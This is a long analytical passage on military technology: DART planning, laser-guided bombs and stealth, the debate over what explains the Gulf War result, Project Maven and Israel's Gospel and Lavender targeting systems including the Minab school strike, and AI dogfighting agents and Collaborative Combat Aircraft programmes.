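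Planning software produced the clearest military benefit. When the United States moved its forces to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, planners used DART to check whether transport plans were feasible and to help revise them. DARPA and an Air Force laboratory had developed the tool quickly from earlier work on automated planning and scheduling. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks by older methods. DARPA said that this one application had more than repaid its 30 years of investment in AI, but it was judging its own spending, and DART was only partly a product of Strategic Computing. The speed gain was still large, though incremental, because DART improved an existing staff task without changing how the force fought. It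 came from a part of the research that had attracted far less attention than the robot vehicle.

### Stealth and precision weapons

Precision weapons and stealth are the usual examples of defence research that produced a leap in military capability. Both grew out of a decision by American officials in the 1970s to use better sensors and weapons to offset the large advantage in tanks that the Soviet Union and its allies had over NATO in Europe.

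Texas Instruments and the Air Force developed a laser-guided bomb in the 1960s. An aircraft shines a laser on the target, a sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and fins steer the bomb towards it. Attacks on the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam allow an unusually clear comparison with earlier weapons. American forces flew more than 800 sorties against the bridge with unguided bombs and other earlier weapons, and lost 11 planes without bringing it down. In May 1972 a single raid by 14 aircraft, most of them carrying laser-guided bombs, wrecked it.

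Between 1978 and 1982, DARPA worked on a more ambitious combination called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front, and a missile would then release small guided weapons above them. In a 1982 test, five of these weapons hit five stationary tanks. The complete system never entered service, but the work contributed to the JSTARS radar aircraft and the ATACMS missile, both of which American forces used in 1991.

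Stealth began with a theory that Project Hindsight could easily have missed. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published a theory of how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, used it in a program that predicted how strongly a shape made of flat panels would reflect radar. DARPA paid for early studies and tests, and Lockheed's small trial aircraft flew in 1977. The F-117, the combat aircraft that followed, was ready for service in 1983. The programme cost about $6.6 billion for 59 aircraft, including about $2 billion for development.

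The military electronics of the period also drew on research done for other purposes. According to an essay in American Affairs, the chips in the F-15 fighter's radar, which could pick out aircraft flying below it, descended from chips that DARPA had commissioned for analysing the weather. The essay links this to the Israeli air force's victory over Syria above the Bekaa Valley in 1982, when it shot down more than 80 aircraft and lost almost none in air combat. It is plausible that the radar chips came from the weather research, but the two air forces were unequally trained, so the battle cannot show how much of the result came from the chips. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the Gulf War.

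### What explains the result of the Gulf War

In January 1991 a US-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces that had occupied Kuwait. The ground attack started after 38 days and lasted 100 hours. Iraq's army, which many analysts had expected to inflict thousands of deaths, collapsed. About 240 of the coalition's nearly 800,000 troops died in combat.

William Perry, who had directed the Pentagon's research in the late 1970s, credited the new technology in a 1991 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Desert Storm and Deterrence*. He pointed to the combination of three things: sensors and communications that showed commanders the battlefield, the suppression of air defences, and precision weapons. The record of the F-117s supported his view. They flew about 2 per cent of the coalition's attack missions and struck heavily defended targets in Baghdad without a loss. Aircraft with infrared sensors also destroyed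 dug-in tanks at night, one bomb at a time, on a scale no air force had achieved before.

Perry had helped to launch some of the programmes he praised, and later reviews supported more modest claims. GAO reported in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that the F-117s had hit their targets with 41 to 60 per cent of their bombs, not the 80 per cent the Pentagon had claimed. The aircraft flew only at night, so darkness as well as stealth protected them. About nine in ten of the coalition's bombs were unguided. Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen, who summarised the Air Force's official survey of the air war, thought that the ingredients of a revolution were visible but that someone would still have to make it happen. Krepinevich similarly saw the war as a preview.

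The political scientist Stephen Biddle raised a more fundamental challenge in *Victory Misunderstood* (International Security, 1996). He sought to explain why the coalition's losses were so low, at fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers. That was less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the 1967 war and less than a twentieth of the German rate in the conquests of 1939 and 1940. He argued that bombing alone could not explain the low losses, because thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the air campaign and many of their crews stood and fought. The coalition still had to win close battles, which it did almost without loss.

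His main case is the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February an American cavalry regiment met part of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans' thermal sights, which detect heat, let them see through the dust, while the Iraqis could not see them. Within a few hours the Americans had destroyed a much larger force and lost one soldier to enemy fire. Technology clearly mattered, but the Iraqis had also made serious mistakes. Many had parked their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them in below ground. American shells could go straight through the piles, which also showed the gunners where to aim. The Iraqis had posted too few lookouts ahead of their main force, so the attack surprised them, and their gunnery was poor.

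American analysts had reconstructed the battle in great detail for a computer simulation, and Biddle used it to change one condition at a time. American losses rose when the simulated Americans lacked thermal sights or air support. They also rose sharply when the Americans kept all their technology but the Iraqis avoided their worst mistakes. Biddle concluded that neither technology nor skill was enough alone. New weapons let a skilled force punish errors far more severely than before, and a poorly trained army makes many errors. He cited as support the US Marines, who also had very few losses, though some fought in tanks of 1960s design. He warned that a government that cut training to pay for new weapons could lose the advantage it was trying to buy.

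Critics replied in the same journal in 1997. Keaney argued that Biddle had separated the ground battle too firmly from the air campaign. The objection is important because an army that has spent over five weeks under bombing, short of supplies and sleep, will keep a worse lookout and shoot less well. American technology may therefore have caused some of what looks like poor Iraqi skill. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts questioned how much one war, and a simulation of one battle, could show about the future. Biddle's comparison with the Marines also has a weakness, since many Marines faced front-line conscripts who were readier to surrender than the Republican Guard.

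Biddle replied that the surviving Iraqi units had still manoeuvred and fired back, so a collapse of morale could not account for the battles they lost. Daryl Press added evidence in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War and the Future of Warfare* (2001), arguing that bombing had neither cut the Iraqi army's communications and supplies enough to paralyse it nor destroyed its ability to move. In his view, the coalition's ground forces were so superior that they would have won easily without the long air campaign. His argument weakens the case for air power but leaves the ground forces' technology, such as thermal sights, as part of the explanation for the victory.

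The disagreement is over whether the same weapons would have produced a similar result against a competent army. The simulation suggests they would not, although nobody can check it against a real war. The 1999 Kosovo war is a partial test, because Serbian forces hid their vehicles, built decoys and moved often. NATO first claimed to have destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks and later reduced the figure to 93, but its investigators found only 14 wrecks. A Serbian battery also shot down an F-117 with a missile designed in the 1960s. Both examples support Biddle's view that the gains depend heavily on the opponent. Even so, NATO forced Serbia to withdraw from Kosovo without losing a soldier in combat, which few earlier air forces could have attempted.

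Later work built on both technologies. Cloud and smoke had blocked laser guidance in 1991, so the Air Force and Navy developed a cheap kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite navigation, and first used it over Kosovo in 1999. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American-led forces used from the air in 1991, about a third in 1999 and about two-thirds in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008, when it already had newer stealth aircraft in service.

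## Software that finds targets: Project Maven and Israel's systems

Guided weapons can hit almost anything whose position is known, so finding the target became the harder part. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched. In 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, created a team to apply machine learning to the problem, and its work became known as Project Maven. The Maven Smart System, software that grew out of the project, helped American forces choose targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. By then, Israel had used its own systems in Gaza.

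### From drone video to a command system

Maven's first task was to label objects such as vehicles in drone video. By December 2017, people had labeled 150,000 images to train the models, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Project Maven*. American forces began using the models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project.

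Google, the original AI contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, joined soon after Google left, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, although Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) dates its replacement of Google to 2024. For several years the defence contractor ECS Federal managed the work, hiring and dropping software firms as needed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for CSET, counts at least 21 companies and perhaps as many as 70, including Palantir, which later became joint lead contractor.

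The project's purpose also changed. Its first army partner was an intelligence brigade, but Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted to link intelligence directly to the units that fire weapons. The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, was willing to work with him. From 2020 the corps tested the software in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, with a new round of development every 90 days. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early test in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a disused tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

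Temporary research arrangements paid for most of this early work, so the contracts are a better guide to its cost than any single budget line. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports the first large award made directly to Palantir, and *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (GovCon Wire, 2024) covers a second, made four months later. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling because it expected many more users, officials told DefenseScoop (2025).

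| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million over five years | Contract ceiling, for thousands of users at five regional commands |
| September 2024 | $99.8 million over five years | Fixed-price contract giving all the services access |
| May 2025 | $795 million | Increase that took the May 2024 ceiling to $1,275 million |
| After May 2025 | $329 million | Total obligated under the same contract |
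| Fiscal 2027 | $2.3 billion | Request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together |

The obligations figure comes from HigherGov, a contracts database, and is about a quarter of the ceiling. Some press totals are far higher. Tom's Hardware describes growth from $480 million to $10 billion in 14 months, but the $10 billion is the ceiling of an Army agreement that replaced 75 separate Palantir contracts. That agreement covers data and software across the whole service over a decade, so its ceiling does not measure spending on Maven.

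The number of people using Maven has grown faster than the money obligated to it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Every American regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, which is a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. Not every user chooses targets. The Marine Corps, for example, has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

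NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, and Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The Polish contract is worth about $300 million over five years, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), a Romanian account of a Politico report. The Polish defence minister said he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one had offered comparable abilities. Other European governments are less comfortable with an American product, and the Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028.

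### From sensor to weapon

An attack planned with Maven passes through six steps, which CSIS and Probasco describe in similar terms.

1. **Sensor data.** Satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and written reports feed the system. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources in 2024.
2. **Detection.** Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles, say, a missile launcher.
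3. **Fusion.** The software places the detections on one live map, together with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces.
4. **Nomination.** An analyst checks the label and proposes the object as a target. Since late 2024 commercial language models have also helped by summarising documents and answering questions.
5. **Approval.** A commander decides whether to attack. The software carries the request up the chain of command and records the answer.
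6. **Assignment.** An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator picks one, sends the order and later uses the same screen to look at the damage.

Learned models save the most time in detection, where they replace hours of looking. The saving in fusion comes mainly from ordinary data engineering, because older sensors used incompatible formats and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, cutting collection from 97 hours to 7 in a 100-hour job would make the job ten times faster, even if the analysis took just as long. A large gain in speed is therefore weak evidence that the AI itself is good.

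Software saves the least time on approval, if people do it properly. A commander can receive a better-organized file sooner, but still has to judge whether the building has been identified correctly and whether the likely civilian harm is acceptable. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding".

### What the gains were measured against

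The best-known result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American history.

The comparison behind the hundredfold saving in staff has weaknesses. The 2003 cell worked against a real enemy, while the corps fired at practice targets on a range it knew. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, because the system is still in use, and relied partly on interviews with the people who had built it. Twenty years of better networks and cheaper computing would also have reduced the staff somewhat without any AI. The result is good evidence that far fewer people can now move a target through the process, but it does not show that the targets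 they choose in war are equally sound.

The army's goal after these exercises was for a unit to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. In a cell of 20 people who did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven's accuracy has been much less impressive than its speed. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against Afghanistan's dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks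 that had lost their turrets also caused problems. These figures are at least two years old, and the models have probably improved since.

Human review corrects only some of the errors. If the software labels a lorry as a launcher, an analyst can reject the label. If it misses a launcher, an analyst who relies on the software will miss it too. Soldiers in the exercises switched an algorithm off when they noticed its accuracy falling, and when changing weather made one worse, they had its developers improve it. Judging when to do this takes practice, which is harder to provide for 100,000 users than for one corps.

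Press accounts of how much the software speeds up targeting disagree too widely to be of much use. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that the time needed to deliver targeting information fell from 12 hours to less than a minute. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that the whole process shrank from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Neither explains which steps its figures cover.

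### The war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the scale was double that of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. Both can be true if CSIS means the number of targets a headquarters could process and Cooper means the bombing itself. The tenfold figure may come from an anonymous intelligence official in Manson's book, who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

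The pace fell after the first day. Officials counted more than 2,000 targets after 96 hours, which works out at roughly 330 a day for the second to fourth days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Manson puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, so American forces were attacking about 7 per cent as many targets as the software could supposedly handle. Even if that capacity is exaggerated, the supply of bombs, aircraft and worthwhile targets probably limited the pace more than the speed of staff work did.

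Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the first day was different because Central Command had built up a list of fixed sites over decades, while AI mostly helps to find targets that move or that nobody has identified. If so, much of the opening attack depended on work that people had done slowly, long before the war, and Maven's contribution was to organise it.

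One of those fixed sites was a compound in the southern town of Minab, where American missiles hit an elementary school on the first day. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though counts differ. A Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, reported that the main targeting database still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the database. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders also bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, because they wanted targets quickly.

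Officials and former officers disagree about how far AI was to blame. Some officials told Bloomberg that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the list and argue that a computer comparing old and new satellite pictures would probably have caught the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* traces the fault to a 1980s database that depends on manual entries and whose replacement is years late.

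These accounts are fairly consistent. The error was human and predated Maven, but a faster process gave people less time to notice it, and some of them assumed that the machine was checking. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, leaving one such specialist at Central Command. After the attack, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that such a check was already feasible. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

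Nobody outside the government can work out an error rate for the 13,000 strikes. The Pentagon has not released its report on Minab, and by early July it had not ordered the detailed damage review that normally follows such a case. It is also unknown how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found and how many it only displayed after people had listed them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that without checks on the effects of AI-assisted operations, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse.

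Evidence about Maven's early years is similarly limited. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and reports that harm rose after its introduction. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the rise may have had other causes. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but it could not determine who was inside. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing two of the three men in it. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

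The military effect of the campaign in Iran is also in doubt. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios, quoted by O'Connor. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Bombing has often failed to force a settlement, so the outcome is weak evidence of the software's quality. But it does show that a shortage of targets was not what kept the United States from achieving its aims.

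### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israel's air force ran short of targets while the fighting continued, so in 2019 the army set up a directorate to produce more. One of the army's systems, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and another, Lavender, deals with people.

Aviv Kochavi, the Israeli army's former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year. During the 11-day war of May 2021, a new system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked about half of them. These figures imply a 730-fold increase, but they compare a peacetime year with a war, when far more people were collecting and sorting intelligence on Gaza.

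Strikes make a better comparison, because the army counted them in both wars. In 2014 it attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days. After the Hamas attack of October 2023 it struck 15,000 in 35 days, according to army figures collected by Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. The daily rate rose about fourfold, from roughly 100–120 targets to almost 430. Software cannot account for all of even this increase, since the army also used many more aircraft and bombs and allowed more harm to civilians.

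Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an article that Abraham published in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known militants, such as how they communicated, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked several hundred cases by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

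Republic World and others wrongly call the remaining tenth a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people whom a system marks. If a tenth of the 37,000 were marked wrongly, the false positive rate would be less than 0.2 per cent, or 3,700 people out of a population of more than two million. The figure from the sample is the share of marked people who should not have been on the list. It matters more to a commander, because it means that one attack in ten would be aimed at the wrong person even if every bomb hit its target. The true share could be higher, as Abraham's sources said that the software sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants.

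The army disputes this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Both sides agree that the system exists and that people approved the attacks, but they disagree about whether those people really examined the targets. The army has not published records that would settle the question.

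Whether more targets produced more military effect is also disputed. The army's supporters can point to the deaths of most of Hamas's senior commanders and the destruction of much of its arsenal. But one of Abraham's sources complained that the system emphasised quantity over quality, and many of the people on Lavender's list were junior. In January 2025, after 15 months of war, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that targeting more junior fighters wore Hamas down more slowly than the number of strikes implies.

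### A new ability, or the old process run faster

Of the programmes considered so far, Maven has the strongest record on time, cost and use in combat. It took nine years to go from labelled pictures to use in a major war. The $329 million obligated under its main contract is about a twentieth of what the F-117 programme cost, although that figure excludes other contracts, the satellites and drones that supply the data, and work that some companies did at a loss.

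The case that Maven is a change in kind rests on the size of the gain in the exercises, where 20 people did work that had taken 2,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, and Krepinevich's threshold for a revolution was often a factor of ten. Maven also gave Army artillery units easier access to satellite images, so a small team can now search them and send a target to a launcher. The 18th Airborne Corps changed its procedures along with its software, the kind of adoption that Krepinevich thought was decisive in the fighting of 1940.

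On the other hand, all six steps existed in 2003, the weapons are of familiar types, and a commander still approves each attack. The gain is also smaller in the stages closer to combat. It is a hundredfold in staff numbers and perhaps tenfold in processing, but only twofold in the opening bombardment by Cooper's account, and nobody has shown any gain in the outcome of a war. Maven has not forced Iran to give up an established military skill, which Hundley's test requires.

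Measures of a targeting system should also count errors, since the system is useful only to the extent that its targets are real. Suppose a staff approves 100 targets a day, of which 5 are wrong. A faster process lets it approve 1,000, but hurried reviewers now miss 100 mistakes. Correct strikes rise about 9.5 times, from 95 to 900, while wrong ones rise twentyfold. The army can truthfully report a tenfold gain in speed, but the gain in useful capability is smaller, especially if the wrong strikes create new enemies or drive away allies. The legal objections to 20-second reviews are therefore also reasons to doubt the claimed capability.

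Maven looks like a breakthrough in staff work but an incremental improvement in warfare. Its effect on warfare could be greater against an opponent with thousands of moving targets, such as ships and mobile missile launchers, because finding them quickly would matter far more than it did for fixed sites in Iran.

Opponents have so far responded with old methods such as camouflage. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Snow and missing turrets made Maven's models fail without any enemy intending it, so deliberate deception should work at least as well until developers retrain the models.

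Later work has clearly built on earlier work. Labelled video led to a shared map, which led to fire control and then to a system that several allies have bought. Data connections and staff habits carry over from one war to the next, but detection models carry over less well. A force that moved from the Middle East to the western Pacific would have to collect and label much of its imagery again.

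## AI pilots: from simulated dogfights to uncrewed wingmen

Maven recommends targets and leaves the flying and shooting to people. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, wanted software that would fly the fighter itself. In August 2020 an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered production of the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters. The link between the contest and the jets is weaker than the dates suggest, because the jets went into production before DARPA had finished teaching its agents to fight with real sensors.

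### The contest of August 2020

DARPA staged the AlphaDogfight Trials as a low-risk rehearsal for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). It chose the dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to get behind the other, because pilots must master it before attempting harder missions. The programme's manager said the aim was to earn the respect of fighter pilots (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). Eight teams, from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, had less than a year to build an AI agent.

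Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the AlphaDogfight Trials, beating Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the final. Its agent then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The organisers' own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), describes how the agent won with quick, accurate gunfire as the aircraft first met. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of flight, but lost that fight too.

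Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, since an agent that won only 55 per cent of such fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty. But Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so the advantage was probably real, at least under the simulator's rules.

Those rules helped the agent. It knew the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude at every moment, which Aviation Today (2020) noted never happens in a real war. The gun was also simplified, with the simulator counting damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the agent's nose. Damage built up fastest at 500 feet, half as fast at 1,750 feet, and not at all at 3,000. Because the simulator didn't model shells in flight, the agent never had to aim ahead of a moving aircraft.

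According to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the losing agents, Heron's agent relied on head-on shots, which fighter pilots seldom take, and pilots do not normally train in virtual reality. The simulator did favour the human in one respect, because Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the g-force of a tight turn.

### How reinforcement learning trains a pilot

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how Lockheed Martin's team used this method.

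1. **Rewards.** The simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent. A beginner almost never hits anything, so it would receive no signal to learn from. The engineers added smaller rewards for pointing at the opponent and getting behind it, and penalties for flying too low or straying in front of its gun.
2. **Specialists.** They trained three separate agents. One looked for a safe position behind the opponent, another took risky shots that did the most damage, and the last took cautious shots. Each needed up to a month.
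3. **Opponents.** Each agent began against easy, scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, it also met harder ones, including earlier versions of itself, and it fought most often against those that gave it trouble.
4. **Selection.** A further network, trained for up to a week, learned to choose ten times a second which specialist should fly.

The team also found that an agent could behave differently on a different model of graphics processor. The outputs differed by only about one part in a million, but the agent adjusted its controls 50 times a second, and the small differences accumulated until the simulated aircraft flew a different path, sometimes turning a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. That method cannot remove the much larger differences between a simulation and a real aircraft.

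### Into the air

ACE moved the agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Two pilots sat in the cockpit for safety. Engineers revised the software overnight and flew it again the next morning, changing more than 100,000 lines in all, as reported in FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

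In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes an Air Force officer as saying in a video that the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. GZERO Media reported that the military did not say which side won, so there is no published result from the air to compare with the 5–0 result in simulation. DARPA can fairly claim that a learned agent safely flew a full-size fighter close to another one. That goes further than the Pilot's Associate of the 1980s, which never left the simulator.

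The ACE flights kept the simulator's most useful advantage. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the agent received the opponent's data directly and did not have to find it with sensors. The agent had fewer than 100 numbers to process, while a fighter's sensors can produce megabits every second. Warning receivers also report threats that are not there, and infrared cameras lose aircraft that stand out poorly against the sky. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation, a fighter's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. Search, a test pilot of uncrewed aircraft, adds that ACE needed tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists to fly one hand-built aircraft, and that this approach would not work for a fleet.

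Researchers began to close the sensor gap in April 2026 with a test called HAVE HEAT, in which the X-62A carried an infrared pod that fed live data to the agent (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The agent used the data to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet, each time reaching a position from which to attack, over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company did not report how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to get away, so the test is better evidence that the sensor and the agent work together than that they could win a fight.

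### Beyond visual range

Even a perfect dogfighter would have limited value, because fighting beyond visual range is now the main type of air combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) attributes this gradual shift to better missiles and sensors. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), deals with these longer-range fights between groups of aircraft. DARPA's *AIR* lists the problems that earlier research avoided, including real sensors, larger battles and an enemy who tries to deceive.

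AIR uses ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets a pilot hand control to an agent by flipping a switch. The first flight under AI control was in July 2026. DARPA (2026) described it as a step towards the CCA, though Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, conceded that "many hard questions remain" about how far to trust such agents in combat. He told Aerospace America that AIR is the first programme in which agents must work with the same sensors and limited information as pilots in the operational fleet.

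The agents will follow a syllabus much like a new pilot's, starting with dogfights, then one-against-one fights at growing distances, then two against two, and finally four against four, which can take a new human pilot one or two years to master. By late 2026 they had barely begun. DARPA has put more than $132 million into AIR and plans to pass the finished agents to the CCA programme when AIR ends.

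### The uncrewed wingmen

A CCA is a jet without a cockpit that flies alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. According to Geekweek's *1000 lojalnych skrzydłowych dla F-35 i F-47. Amerykanie budują potężną flotę*, it could carry extra missiles and sensors, scout ahead, or force an enemy to deal with many aircraft at once. The Air Force does not intend it to replace crewed fighters.

Two companies are building the first version. General Atomics makes the FQ-42A Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril makes the FQ-44A Fury, which first flew that October. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that each went from contract to first flight in under 18 months. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts, along with separate contracts for the software that flies the mission (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*).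 Anduril's first production aircraft left the assembly line in July.

Most of the table's figures for past spending and total cost come from Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). Primary Ignition is an investors' site that draws on the trade press, so these figures are less reliable than the budget figures.

| Item | Billions of dollars | Status |
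|---|---|---|
| Development since fiscal 2024 | 1.91 | Spent, before the fiscal 2027 request |
| Fiscal 2027, all in the ordinary budget | 2.58 | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027, House authorisation bill | 2.44 | Passed by the House only |
| Fiscal 2027, House Appropriations Committee | 2.54 | Approved in committee |
| Buying the first 150 aircraft | 4.5 | Trade estimate |
| Buying and developing the first 150 | 8.9 | Trade estimate |

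The budget rows come from the Congressional Research Service. If the $1.91 billion covers three fiscal years, the programme received about $0.64 billion a year, and the new request is about four times that. Primary Ignition's breakdown of the request includes $996.5 million for buying aircraft. None of this money depends on reconciliation, unlike the money for Drone Dominance. However, Congress had not passed a defence appropriation by early December.

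Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV* reports an earlier target price of $20 million per aircraft. DonanımHaber's *ABD, 2032’ye kadar 500 otonom savaş uçağı işletecek* gives about $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35, and reports that officials say costs are running below that. The trade estimate also comes to $30 million each for the first 150, or $59 million with development included. The $59 million figure would fall if the Air Force bought many more.

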